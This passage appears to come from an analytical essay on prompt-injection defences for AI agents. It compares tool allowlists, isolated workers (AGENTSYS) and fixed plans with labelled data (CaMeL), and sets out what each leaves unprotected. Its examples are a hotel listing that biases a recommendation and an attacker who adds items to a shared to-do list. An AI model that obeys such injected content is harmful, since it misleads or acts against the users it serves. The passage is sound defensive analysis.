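| Design | What holds even if a model obeys the injected text | Tasks and harms it leaves out |
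|---|---|---|
| Tools chosen in advance | The agent can't use a tool outside the list | Tasks whose next tool depends on what the agent reads; harm done with the permitted tools |
| Isolated workers (AGENTSYS) | Raw outside text never enters the main agent's context | False values in the correct format |
| Fixed plan and labelled data (CaMeL) | Outside text can't add steps, and labelled data goes only where the policies allow | Tasks that nobody can plan from the request alone; mistakes in the policies; false content in permitted values |

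The guarantees also assume that the ordinary software has no faults and that the user's request is genuine. They cover only the agent's actions. If a hotel's listing leads the quarantined model to rate the hotel the best in town, a user who asked for a recommendation gets a bad one, even though the agent took no action outside the plan. Debenedetti and colleagues noted this limit in 2024, and He and colleagues also exclude attacks that change only what an agent writes, such as a biased review of a scientific paper. The false bank message in Blue41's test of bunq would also fall in this category.

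No defence can protect an agent carrying out certain requests. In an example from He and colleagues, a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that other people can edit. An attacker can add an item to the list without injecting anything, and the agent would be following its user's instructions by doing it. "Answer this morning's email" is almost as hard to defend. A planner that hasn't seen the email can write little more than "read each message and do what seems right", which doesn't limit what the agent may do.

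General-purpose agents, which can read anything and do anything their users could, seem likely to remain vulnerable to injected instructions. A better model helps by lowering the success rate, but an attacker who can rehearse will look for the cases that still work. Much office work can be protected by limiting the agent to steps fixed in advance. For example, a person could write down the steps for paying an invoice that matches an order, and injected instructions can't make an agent limited to those steps take any others. Handling a morning's email is harder to specify in advance, and how much of what people want from agents is like that remains an open question. CaMeL's loss of about 20% on benchmark tasks is early evidence, but the tasks in that benchmark, AgentDojo, have a correct answer that code can check, and real requests are often vaguer.
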